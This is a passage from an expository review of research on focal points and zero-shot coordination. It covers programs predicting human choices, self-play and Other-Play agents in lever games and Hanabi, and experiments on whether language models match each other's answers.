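The simulations provide little evidence about coordination with people. As Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't very surprising that two robots running the same algorithm reach the same answer. The robots could still fail if the rules left several objects tied, so the simulations mainly measured how often a random set of objects contains one that the rules can single out.

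Even identical programs can choose different focal points if they see different things. In *Formation of the Focal Point in an environment for Multiple Autonomous Robots*, Motomura and colleagues (1995) tried several focal point algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach the same object at the same time. If a hill hides one of two trees from the first robot, the remaining tree looks unique to that robot but not to its partner.

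### Scoring a set of options

Zuckerman and colleagues adapted the rules for playing with people. They combined the two kinds of uniqueness into one property, singularity, and added firstness, which favours the option that comes first in a list or is closest to the player. Their example is a game in which two players each win $50 if they pick the same number from the list 15, 18, 100, 8, 13. An option gets a point each time a rule favours it:

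| Number | Centrality | Extremeness | Firstness | Singularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (one of only two odd numbers) | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 (middle of the list) | 1 (largest) | 0 | 1 (only one with three digits) | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 (smallest) | 0 | 1 (only one with one digit) | 2 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (odd, and the only prime) | 2 |

The program picks 100. The gap between the best and second-best scores, here one point, indicates how easy the game should be.

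The result depends on the programmer's decisions. If the programmer hadn't thought of counting digits, 15, 100 and 13 would tie with two points each. The order of the list matters too. If the same numbers ran from smallest to largest, 8 would gain the point for firstness and 100 would lose the one for centrality, so the program would pick 8. The program needs data about people to determine whether they count digits, notice primes or care more about order than size.

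### Learning from people's choices

Zuckerman and colleagues collected such data with three games. In the first, internet users saw a five-by-five board of white, yellow and red squares. The board held three identical piles of money and a starting square, and players had to pick the pile that most other players would pick. In the second, students saw the sex, age, height and profession of five candidates and tried to elect the same one as an unseen partner. In the third, students saw a row of seven circles, rectangles and triangles and tried to mark the same shape as a partner.

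The researchers then trained two kinds of program, a decision tree and a small neural network, to predict which option a person would choose. Some learned from a raw description of each game, which for the piles was a code for the contents of each of the 25 squares. Others learned only from each option's scores for centrality, extremeness, firstness and singularity. From these scores, they could learn how much weight people give to each property.

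Suppose people prefer a pile on a rare colour. In the raw description, such a pile can appear on almost any square and the rare colour can be any of the three, so a program has to learn each case as if it were a separate pattern. In the rewritten description, the pile always has high singularity.

| Game | Options | Players | Random guessing | Gain from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piles of money | 3 | Over 275 internet users, about 3,000 boards in all | 33% | 28 percentage points |
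| Candidates | 5 | 82 students | 20% | 22 percentage points |
| Shapes | 7 | 78 students, ten rows each | 14% | 18 percentage points |

Programs trained on the raw descriptions predicted people's choices only slightly better than random guessing. Rewriting the descriptions raised the programs' success rates by 40 to 80 per cent. Decision trees and neural networks did about equally well, so the description mattered much more than the learning method. A program that used the four properties with fixed weights, without learning from anyone, did better than the programs trained on raw descriptions but worse than those trained on rewritten ones.

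In the researchers' example, one pile is on a yellow square three steps from the start, and another is two steps away on a white square, which is a more common color. The program with fixed weights gives the first pile a score of 0.75 and the second 0.69, so it picks the pile on yellow. If most people go to the nearest pile, a program that learns from their choices can give distance more weight.

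On the boards with piles, the trained program was right about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly how often it agreed with people who were trying to match each other. Its success rate rose to 78 per cent when one pile scored far above the others. The program can calculate this gap before choosing, which gives some indication of when it is likely to fail.

The study doesn't compare the program's success with how often two people would match on the same boards, so it can't show whether the program is as good a partner as a person. For instance, if most people were split evenly between two piles, no program could match them much more than 50 per cent of the time.

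### A game with some conflict

Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, studied a game in which players compete as well as coordinate. The game, called Bargaining Table, resembles the disc game of Isoni and colleagues. A nine-by-nine board contains a blue square for one player, an orange square for the other, and several discs worth different numbers of points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 per cent of its value. The natural focal point is to assign each disc to the nearer square.

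With such a small penalty, it is tempting to claim too much. Suppose that a disc is worth 1 point and that the orange player assigns it to blue with probability q. The blue player can then expect

```
from claiming the disc:   q × 1 − (1 − q) × 0.2 = 1.2q − 0.2
from giving it up:        −0.2q
```

so claiming is better for blue whenever q is above 1/7.

To predict when people would follow the focal point, the researchers had 38 students play ten random boards each. They also measured how much each student cared about other people's payoffs by having them divide resources between themselves and someone else. They then trained a model made up of many decision trees on this measure and features of the board to predict whether a student would assign the discs by nearness. The model was right 85 per cent of the time, but only 68 per cent without the measure of concern for others.

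The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the students followed the focal point on only 131 of the 380 boards. A program that always predicted they wouldn't would have been right 66 per cent of the time, so features of the board added almost nothing by themselves. The 85 per cent may also be too high, because the researchers tested the model on randomly chosen boards and it had usually seen the same student play other boards. Since the measure is a fairly precise number, the model may have used it to recognise individual students rather than to learn how generous people play.

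The researchers then built several agents to play against the recorded choices of 93 other students on ten fixed boards. The cooperative agent always assigned discs by nearness, and the greedy agent claimed everything. The adaptive agent used the model to estimate the probability that its partner would follow the focal point. It played cooperatively with that probability and greedily otherwise. Aharon and colleagues later recalculated what both sides earned over the ten boards. In these results, the blue player is either a person or a program, and the orange player is always a person:

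| Blue player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Greedy agent | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive agent | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |

If both players had always followed the focal point, each would have earned 52.

The adaptive agent earned about 12 points more than a person in the same position, but its human partner earned about 12 fewer. Mizrahi and colleagues report that the adaptive agent outperformed every other agent. But in the recalculation, the greedy agent earned slightly more for itself and reduced its partner's score much more.

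Greedy play earned more than cooperative play because people were more generous than the focal point required. The difference in the agents' earnings implies that people gave up nearly a quarter of the value of the discs nearer to them, well above the one-seventh at which claiming those discs becomes worthwhile.

The adaptive agent's predictions helped it only a little. An agent that cooperated about 60 per cent of the time, without predicting anything, would also leave its partner with 16 points. It would earn about 34 points itself, about two points less than the adaptive agent. The adaptive agent also knew its partner's attitude to others, which the human players did not know.

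The cooperative agent, which needed no data, produced the best result for the pair. Aharon and colleagues found that the language model GPT-oss-120B played much like this agent. A good model of what people find focal can make a program better at cooperating with people or at exploiting them, depending on its goal. People who played the adaptive agent repeatedly and saw the results would probably become less generous, but the test couldn't show this because it used choices recorded beforehand.

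### Beyond the original boards and players

Both studies show that a program can learn something about people's focal choices from a few hundred to a few thousand examples, as long as the kind of game stays the same. Zuckerman and colleagues also tested how well programs trained on the boards with piles could predict the choices of 85 students on new boards. When they replaced the three colours with four textures, all the programs did slightly worse. When they also changed the grid to six by four, the program trained on raw descriptions did no better than random guessing, while the one trained on the four properties still got about 62 per cent right.

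This is real transfer, but it depends partly on how the programmer wrote the rules. The rule for singularity counts how many squares look the same, so it works for textures as well as colours. Transfer from one game to another would be harder, because firstness meant distance from the start in the game with piles and first place in the list in the game with candidates. The researchers wrote new rules and trained a new program for each game, and didn't test whether what a program had learned from piles would help it with candidates.

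More open-ended games were also harder to predict. In one version, players could meet on any of eight squares showing trees, grass, stones or a lake. Even with data from 200 students, the program trained on the four properties was right only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

Focal points can differ between populations. Zuckerman and colleagues gave Schelling's four-by-four grid to 81 students in Israel who write from right to left. Forty chose the upper left corner and 32 the upper right, which hadn't stood out in Schelling's results. A program that always chose the upper left would have matched 59 per cent of Schelling's respondents and 49 per cent of these students.

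A change of wording can matter more than that. When the researchers asked "Heads or tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads. When they asked "Tails or heads?", only 13 of 29 did. A program that had learned to say heads regardless of the order would match 77 per cent of people on the first question but 45 per cent on the second.

Programmers can correct for a difference between populations if they know about it. In the game with candidates, 16 per cent of students chose the second candidate when the candidates were listed by number. The share was 27 per cent when they were listed by surname and the second was called Cohen, among four common American names. The researchers had expected this because Cohen is one of the most common surnames in Israel. Giving Cohen a small bonus for singularity improved the program's success rate by 9 per cent.

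When 14 computer science graduate students tried the game with piles in class, the researchers expected them to choose the pile that was the fewest steps away, since the instructions ruled out diagonal moves. Instead, the students tended to choose piles in the same row or column as the start, even when these were farther away. Several of them worked in robotics, where it is best to limit how often a robot turns, and they knew that their partners came from the same class.

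## Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves

A designer can train an agent to coordinate without any record of people's choices, using only the game's rewards. In self-play, the agent repeatedly plays with copies of itself and learns to do more of whatever earns a reward. This method produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player games like these, where one side wins what the other loses, it doesn't matter which optimal strategy the training finds because they are all interchangeable, but the choice matters a great deal in coordination games.

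*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that have to swerve to avoid each other. Left and right work equally well, provided that both robots choose the same side. Early in training, the copies match on one side slightly more often by luck. The rewards make that side more common, and soon they always use it. Another training run may settle on the other side, so robots from separate runs crash half the time, even though robots from the same run always pass safely.

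Each training run has produced a private convention that only the agent's own copies share. Researchers detect such conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. Good cross-play scores are a first step towards zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding with a partner the agent has never met.

### The odd lever

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no labels, so players can identify the tenth by its reward but can't tell the other nine apart.

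An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers that earn 1.0 when both players choose the same one. In cross-play, where its partner was trained separately, the partner has also settled on one of the nine, so they match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the tenth lever. Self-play never finds this solution, because an agent that knows which lever its partner will pull earns more with one of the nine.

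Other-Play changes what the training rewards. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two players' strategies, J their average reward, and φ a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine levers:

```
self-play:    maximise J(π₁, π₂)
Other-Play:   maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ
```

In practice, the designer scrambles the labels separately for each copy at the start of every round, so the copies can't form a habit that depends on them. Suppose an agent pulls the tenth lever with probability q and otherwise pulls one of the nine. With scrambled labels, it and its copy earn on average

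```
0.9 × q² + (1 − q)² / 9
```

This is 0.11 if q is 0 and 0.9 if q is 1, and no value of q in between gives more than 0.9, so the agent learns to pull the tenth lever. In tests with 30 training runs, Other-Play agents from separate runs matched on it, while ordinary self-play agents failed to coordinate.

Other-Play makes the same choice as a team reasoner, for much the same reason, and it also needs a partner who makes that choice. An Other-Play agent earns nothing when paired with an ordinary self-play agent, which never pulls the tenth lever. People may not pull it reliably either. In the similar games with pies, most Italian and Chinese participants avoided the slice that paid slightly less, although the other two were interchangeable. The case for the odd lever is stronger, because two players choosing among the other nine levers match only a ninth of the time, while two players choosing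 between the interchangeable slices match half the time. Still, the pie results are a reason not to assume that people will see it.

### Other-Play in Hanabi

The harder test in 2020 was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 to 5, so the best possible score is 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The players lose a life whenever one of them plays a card that doesn't fit on a stack, and losing a third life ends the game.

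Renaming the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues scrambled them during training. They added Other-Play to an existing method called SAD, and to a version of SAD that also had to predict whether each card was playable. They trained twelve agents of each type, with several network designs:

| Training | Average score with its own copy | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
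| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four types look equally good in self-play, but two SAD agents from separate runs can barely play together, which the second column doesn't show. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took that hint to mean "play your second card".

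The prediction task helped slightly more than Other-Play, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Scrambling the colours also can't remove every private code. The worst partner among the Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well whatever the colours are called.

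Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with the team's best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, the members averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, the same twice and lower three times.

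That was real progress at the time, though a bot that other researchers had programmed by hand in 2017 to play well with people had already averaged about 15. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting numbers, more than twice its score with people. Agents can evidently share habits because they share a design that people don't have.

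### Ties that relabelling cannot break

Other-Play assumes that once the labels are gone, one best strategy remains. Treutlein and colleagues tested this assumption by formalizing the problem as a label-free coordination game. Each designer receives the same game with its states, actions and observations renamed at random, trains a whole team with some learning method, and keeps one player from it. These players then play the original game together. The problem is to find the learning method that gives the highest average reward when every designer uses it.

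Other-Play is not that method, as Treutlein and colleagues show with a game that has two unlabelled levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Each sees the other's first choice before the second round. They can only guess in the first round, so it is worth 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can now tell the levers apart, and two plans will get them a second match: both repeat their choice, or both switch. If they don't match, they guess again.

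Either plan scores 0.5 on average when both players follow it, because half the time they match in the first round and then always gain another point. The plans score equally under Other-Play, which in experiments sometimes learned one and sometimes the other. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a successful first round, and the average falls to −0.5. If half the designers end up with each plan, the overall average is 0, no better than guessing in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain part of the eight-point gap between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play in Hanabi.

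Treutlein and colleagues repaired Other-Play by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several agents, scores them with the same function and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights that all designers shared. The tie-breaker brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical best, and the researchers proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaker is optimal in the label-free game.

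Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider this repair unsatisfactory. It requires designers to agree on the random weights of a network, and strangers can't make arbitrary agreements of that kind. A preference for simple plans would be a more natural tie-breaker and would favour repeating, but it would rely on one plan standing out to all the designers. That plan would be a focal point, so the designers would be reintroducing through the learning method what they had removed from the levers. Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers should be allowed to share general ideas but no code, parameters or random numbers, and they admit that the line between the two is vague.

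The formalism also assumes that everyone knows exactly the same game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that rescue robots from different manufacturers would each have a slightly different picture of a disaster area. Similarly, in a lever game, if one agent has the wrong payoff for a lever, the two players may disagree about which lever is the odd one. Anwar and colleagues train each agent on its own distorted version of the game, and report that such agents can learn to coordinate with new partners despite the differences.

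### Starting from what a hint literally conveys

Off-belief learning avoids private codes in another way, by controlling how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Hanabi player whose partner points out a green card. The player now knows that the card is green. If by convention the two name a card's colour only when it is playable, the player also knows that the card is playable. Self-play agents build up layers of such extra meanings, which vary from one training run to the next.

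A level 1 agent learns to act as if every past move had been random, while expecting all future moves to be as good as its own. A random hint that a card is green still reveals that it is green, but the choice of hint reveals nothing more. In symbols, where π₀ is the random strategy and π₁ the one the agent is learning,

```
value of a situation = average of V(π₁, h) over hidden states h,
                       weighted by how likely each h would be if π₀ had made the past moves
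```

A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. This resembles level-k reasoning, but an ordinary level-1 player gives the best response to a partner whose future moves are random as well as its past ones. Such a player would never give up anything to send a hint, because a random partner wouldn't use it. A level 1 agent in off-belief learning expects its partner to use the hint sensibly, so it learns to give useful ones.

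Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one solution for a given starting strategy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same strategy without a tie-breaker or a list of symmetries. Level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi, which shows how well two players can score with hardly any conventions.

### The cues these methods leave out

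Both groups of researchers say they are not trying to reproduce Schelling's focal points, which depend on labels that mean something to both players. Their methods address the case in which the players have no labels in common. This happens when, for example, two car manufacturers number the same manoeuvres differently, so that a rule such as "choose option 1" would not help their cars coordinate.

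Between people, though, labels are usually the best available means of coordinating. In heads or tails, an agent that must treat the two sides as interchangeable can only choose at random, so it matches any partner half the time, while a program that always says heads would have matched most of Schelling's respondents. The same restriction prevents the agent from favoring noon, the number 1 or Grand Central because of their labels. This restriction is part of the agent's design, so more training won't remove it.

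Some of the cues people use still work after renaming. A single red lever among white ones is the odd one out whatever the colours are called, as long as the designer included the colours in the agent's description of the game. Off-belief learning gets little help even from this kind of puzzle, because nobody has moved yet, so there is no hint to interpret.

### Matching like with like

In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to restore one kind of cue, the resemblance between an action and what it refers to. A customer who shares no language with a shopkeeper might wave a red hat to ask for strawberries rather than blueberries. Ordinary self-play agents are just as likely to use the red hat for blueberries.

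The researchers tested this with a game of hint and guess. Each player has five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C, and both players see both hands. The hinter also knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards, and the pair wins if the guesser then picks a card identical to the target. If the target is 2B and the hinter has a 2B, the natural hint is 2B. In a harder case with two cards per hand, the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. Neither of the hinter's cards shares a number or letter with the target, but a person would show 3C, because showing 1B would suggest the guesser's 1B.

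An ordinary network takes the cards as input and scores each possible action. Nothing in its design connects the card 2B on the table with the action of showing 2B. Ma and colleagues instead fed each action into the network as a card, alongside the cards in view, and used an attention mechanism, which compares its inputs with one another.

| Agent | Success with its own copy | Success in cross-play |
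|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary network with Other-Play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary network with off-belief learning, level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Actions as input, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Actions as input, "similar" group | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Actions as input, "dissimilar" group | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Random play succeeds 28 per cent of the time. Off-belief learning does no better because showing a card as a hint reveals nothing about the target unless the players attach a meaning to it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both older methods, since the researchers ran them only on the ordinary network.

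When the network took actions as input, the training runs split into two groups. Agents in one group showed the card most like the target, and agents in the other showed the card least like it. Agents coordinated well within their own group, but pairs with one agent from each group almost always failed. The two rules are tied, as repeating and switching were. Strangers could follow either rule without any labels, and the new network made both easy to learn without consistently leading agents to one of them.

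Ma and colleagues tested only agents from the similar group with people. Ten students gave hints in 150 games, and both the agents and other students guessed from those hints. Nobody learned the results, so they could not adapt. Students guessed correctly 75 per cent of the time and the agents 77 per cent. The agents picked the same card as the student guesser in 81 per cent of games, compared with 41 per cent for the ordinary network. The agents also handled the harder case with 3C as people would, although they had not been trained on human games.

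The test was small, and the agents never had to give hints that people could understand. It also relied on the researchers already knowing which group played like people. With five cards, a designer might have found this out from the scores, since the similar group did better with its own copies. But with three cards the groups scored 0.81 and 0.80, and when the cards had only numbers, the dissimilar group was marginally ahead in cross-play. In those cases, a designer could not learn from the rewards that people match like with like, so someone would have to add that fact.

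### Watching where the partner looks

A more recent method, MATE, gives agents a cue that arises during play. Two people who have to pick the same card can look at one, notice where the other is looking, and settle on a shared choice. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues built something similar into agents in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026).

In MATE, each agent's network produces a map of which parts of the scene the agent is attending to, and sends it to the partner at every step. During training, MATE also rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents train with Other-Play, so they can't rely on a rule such as "always choose green".

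In the simplest test, two agents had seven steps to look at five cards before each privately chose one. Ordinary self-play agents always matched with their own copies, but in cross-play they matched only at the chance rate of one in five. Other-Play agents stayed at chance even with their own copies, because scrambling the colours and positions left them no basis for choosing the same card. MATE agents matched 87 per cent of the time with their own copies and 82 per cent in cross-play. Their cross-play rate fell to chance whenever the researchers removed the shared maps, the focus on objects or the scrambling.

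In a foraging game, two agents had to reach the same apple, out of eight, to collect it. MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play. In a cooking game where only one agent could see the recipe, MATE scored 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for another recent method. These differences are within measurement uncertainty. The shared maps could help only some of the time in this game, because the agents' fields of view overlapped in about two-thirds of the steps, and in those steps by less than a quarter on average.

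MATE solves an easier problem than Schelling's because its agents can communicate through the shared map. The husband and wife in Schelling's department store can't see each other, and they wouldn't need a focal point if they could. Agents don't have to agree beforehand on what the map's signals mean, but the method requires a partner that broadcasts its attention in the right form. Training also requires a program that picks out the relevant objects, and Benintendi and colleagues haven't tested the method with people.

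### How much people read into a hint

Hanabi also lets researchers compare what people and agents infer from each other's moves. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) starts from the chance that a play would fail if hints had only their literal meaning. For example, the hints might show that a card is red or blue and between 2 and 5. If the red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, the card fits only if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. Among the cards the player can't see, eight match the hints and three of those fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8.

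The convention gap is the average literal chance of failure over many plays, minus the share of plays that actually failed. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, give an example with five plays whose literal chances of failure are 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 per cent, which average 40 per cent. If one of the five fails, the actual rate is 20 per cent and the gap is +20 percentage points.

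If the shuffle is fair and the players use only what happens in the game, the gap tends to zero when the partner's choice of move reveals nothing beyond its literal content. A positive gap shows that the choice revealed something more. The extra information need not come from an agreed code, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

These are the results for 425 human games from a public website, hanab.live, and for off-belief agents playing with their own copies:

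| Players | Literal chance of failure | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The people took plays that looked riskier on a literal reading, and far fewer of these failed than that reading implies. This larger gap doesn't mean they played better, since they averaged 18.5 points and Level 5 averaged about 24.

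Much of what the agents learned matches what people do. Three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from playing a card immediately after the partner hints its colour. This would be reckless if the hint had only its literal meaning, since the colour doesn't reveal the rank. The gap in this situation is +40.3 points for level 5 and +40.9 for people. The agents started from literal meanings and never saw a human game, yet they arrived at this human convention, which suggests that the structure of the game favours it.

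The agents did not learn to use indirect hints, which point to one card but signal that the partner should play another. When people played a card right after a colour hint about a different card, their gap was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 for level 5, which hardly ever made such plays. The clearest cases are 193 plays of cards that no hint had ever touched, which had a literal failure chance of 69.6 per cent but failed only 5.7 per cent of the time. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express such hints, because each level interprets a hint only through the strategy of the level below, and nothing at the lowest level links a hint about one card to a different card.

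The players on this website belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, including the indirect hint, known as the finesse. Pairs with almost no shared history in the data still had a gap of +22.1, presumably because both players had learned the system beforehand. A second collection of 1,858 games gave nearly the same results, but it came from the same community. The human figure therefore measures what people can do with taught conventions. It doesn't show that people find indirect hints naturally salient, or how two strangers who hadn't learned the conventions would interpret a hint.

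Scores fall when only one player uses the conventions. Level 1 averages 21.1 points with a copy of itself but 19.3 with level 5. After a colour hint from level 1, level 5 still tends to play the card at once, and 13.3 per cent of these plays fail, compared with about 1 per cent when level 5 plays with a copy of itself.

Older games between people and hand-written programs are closer to a meeting of strangers. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which 228 people played with one of three programs. Based only on the literal information people had, their plays had a similar chance of failing with all three programs, between 38 and 41 per cent. The actual failure rate was 34 per cent with a program that chose hints without considering what the person would do next, but 18 and 14 per cent with two programs that chose each hint to prompt a particular action. The difference also appeared when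 the same person played with different programs, so people can benefit from a partner that considers how they will respond to its hints.

This did not extend to cards that no hint had touched. When people played such cards with a program as their partner, 84 per cent of the plays failed, more than the 72 per cent expected from the literal information. Among the human pairs from hanab.live, 22 per cent of these plays failed.

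## Language models matched with other language models

Language models are trained to predict text that people have written, so focal points such as Paris, noon and the number 1 appear often in their training data. Agents trained only by self-play have no such background. Two language models have usually learned from much of the same text, which should help them match each other. Ballestero and colleagues measured how much this helps, and how much it hurts when a game rewards players for giving different answers.

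The researchers adapted the tasks of Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, in which some players just pick an answer and others try to match a partner's. They paired people with other people and models with other models. Each of the 12 questions asked for any member of a category, such as a city, a colour, a month or a positive number. The researchers also added a divergence game, in which players earned a reward only if their answers differed.

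The human players were 301 US residents who took part online in November 2025. Each did only one of the tasks and earned $1, plus a possible bonus of $1 that depended on one randomly chosen question. The 16 models included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and several smaller open models. Each model answered every question 50 times in each task, always in a new conversation. These are the average agreement rates:

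| Players | Picking | Matching | Diverging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of one model matched more than twice as often as people did. Even two different models that weren't trying to match gave the same answer more often than two people who were trying to. In the divergence game, where the goal is to give different answers, copies gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did.

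The averages combine models that behaved very differently. These are the rates for copies of five of them:

| Model | Picking | Matching | Diverging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Copies of Gemma 3 agreed almost all the time, whatever the task. Without Gemma 3, the average rate of agreement between copies in the divergence game would be 23 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet and two other models agreed less often when they tried to match than when they didn't. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were better than the others at diverging, but about as good at matching. Aharon and colleagues also found that more reasoning didn't improve matching.

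### Shared habits or reasoning about the partner

Two models could match because each predicts the other's choice, or just because they have the same habits. Commenters debated this on *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an experiment posted on a forum. Five models from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered 75 short prompts and earned a point for every other model that gave the same answer. They did well on "a capital in Europe", where the answer was Paris, and all five answered "pond" for a minor lake, but they didn't all agree on "a moon" or "an island". GPT-5 did best, with an average of 1.84 points per prompt out of a possible 4. On average, two models gave the same answer to 43 per cent of the prompts.

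A commenter objected that this "looks like shared bias, not mutual reasoning", meaning that models trained on similar text give the same answers and would have matched about as often without trying. Someone replied by quoting Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude looked for the answer other models would converge on and called it a Schelling point, a term the instructions hadn't used. But they acknowledged that the experiment had no baseline, because nobody had asked the models the same questions without telling them to match.

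Ballestero and colleagues' picking task provides that baseline, and the question about numbers gives the clearest result. When the models were just picking a number, 5.8 per cent of their answers were 1, well behind 7 at 37.2 per cent. In the matching task, 78.8 per cent were 1. The letter E rose from 7.8 to 50.1 per cent. Tokyo was the most common city in the picking task, but it fell from 44.7 to 7.7 per cent in the matching task, where Paris was the most common. Models that only followed their habits would have given similar answers in both tasks.

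On other questions, habit was enough to produce agreement. Toyota made up 92 per cent of the models' answers when they simply picked a car manufacturer and 98 per cent when they tried to match. Overall, copies agreed 58 per cent of the time without trying, and trying added only 14 percentage points, whereas it more than doubled the rate for people. Pairs of models that agreed more often when picking also tended to agree more often in the other two tasks. Habit therefore explains much of the agreement, as the commenter suggested, but not all of it.

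The model was told to think thoroughly in the matching and divergence tasks but not in the picking task, so some of the switch from 7 to 1 could come from thinking longer rather than from trying to match. Longer thinking can't explain the difference between matching and diverging, because those instructions differed only in whether they rewarded the same answer or different ones. Agreement between copies was 72 per cent when matching and 27 per cent when diverging, so the models responded to the goal.

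The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the strategy in each text without telling it which task the text came from. In the picking task, most texts contained no strategy or just the first thing that came to mind. In the matching task, most discussed what would come to the other player's mind (secondary salience) or which answer was uniquely obvious (Schelling salience). In the divergence game, most discussed obscure answers. The models were much better at describing a suitable strategy than at carrying it out. The share of texts with a suitable strategy rose by 68 percentage points in both games, while agreement changed by only 14 points in one and 31 in the other.

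Written reasoning is weaker evidence than choices, because a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer. The reasoning can also vary between replies to the same information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples from a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that its partner's reasoning was 80 per cent similar to its own. In one reply, it concluded that both players would see the case for defecting, and it defected. In another, it treated its own choice as evidence of what its partner would do, and it cooperated.

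A newer test suggests that habits and reasoning can work together. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, from November 2026, is self-published, on a website that copies of Anthropic's Claude build. It put the same questions to eight groups of 40 fresh copies of one Claude model. One group just answered, and another tried to give the answer that most of the group would give:

| Question | Just answering | Trying to match |
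|---|---|---|
| Any number from 1 to 100 | 37 (all 40 copies) | 42 (37 copies) |
| Any city | Lisbon (39) | Paris (40) |
| Any month | October (40) | January (40) |
| Any letter | K (22), M (17) | A (40) |

On the question about numbers, trying to match lowered the agreement rate from 100 to 86 per cent. The copies would have matched more often by giving their usual answer, as would Claude 4 Sonnet in the earlier experiment. One copy explained that it had chosen the first option when a question listed options, and otherwise the answer the model usually gives. It took these usual answers to be 7 for a number from 1 to 10, 42 for a number from 1 to 100, and Paris, but was right only about the 7.

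The copies were reasoning about each other, and they still coordinated on 42 and Paris because nearly all of them had the same mistaken idea of what they usually answer. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests why the two sides of the dispute are hard to separate. Secondary salience normally requires a good guess about the partner, but copies can coordinate on a wrong guess if they all make it.

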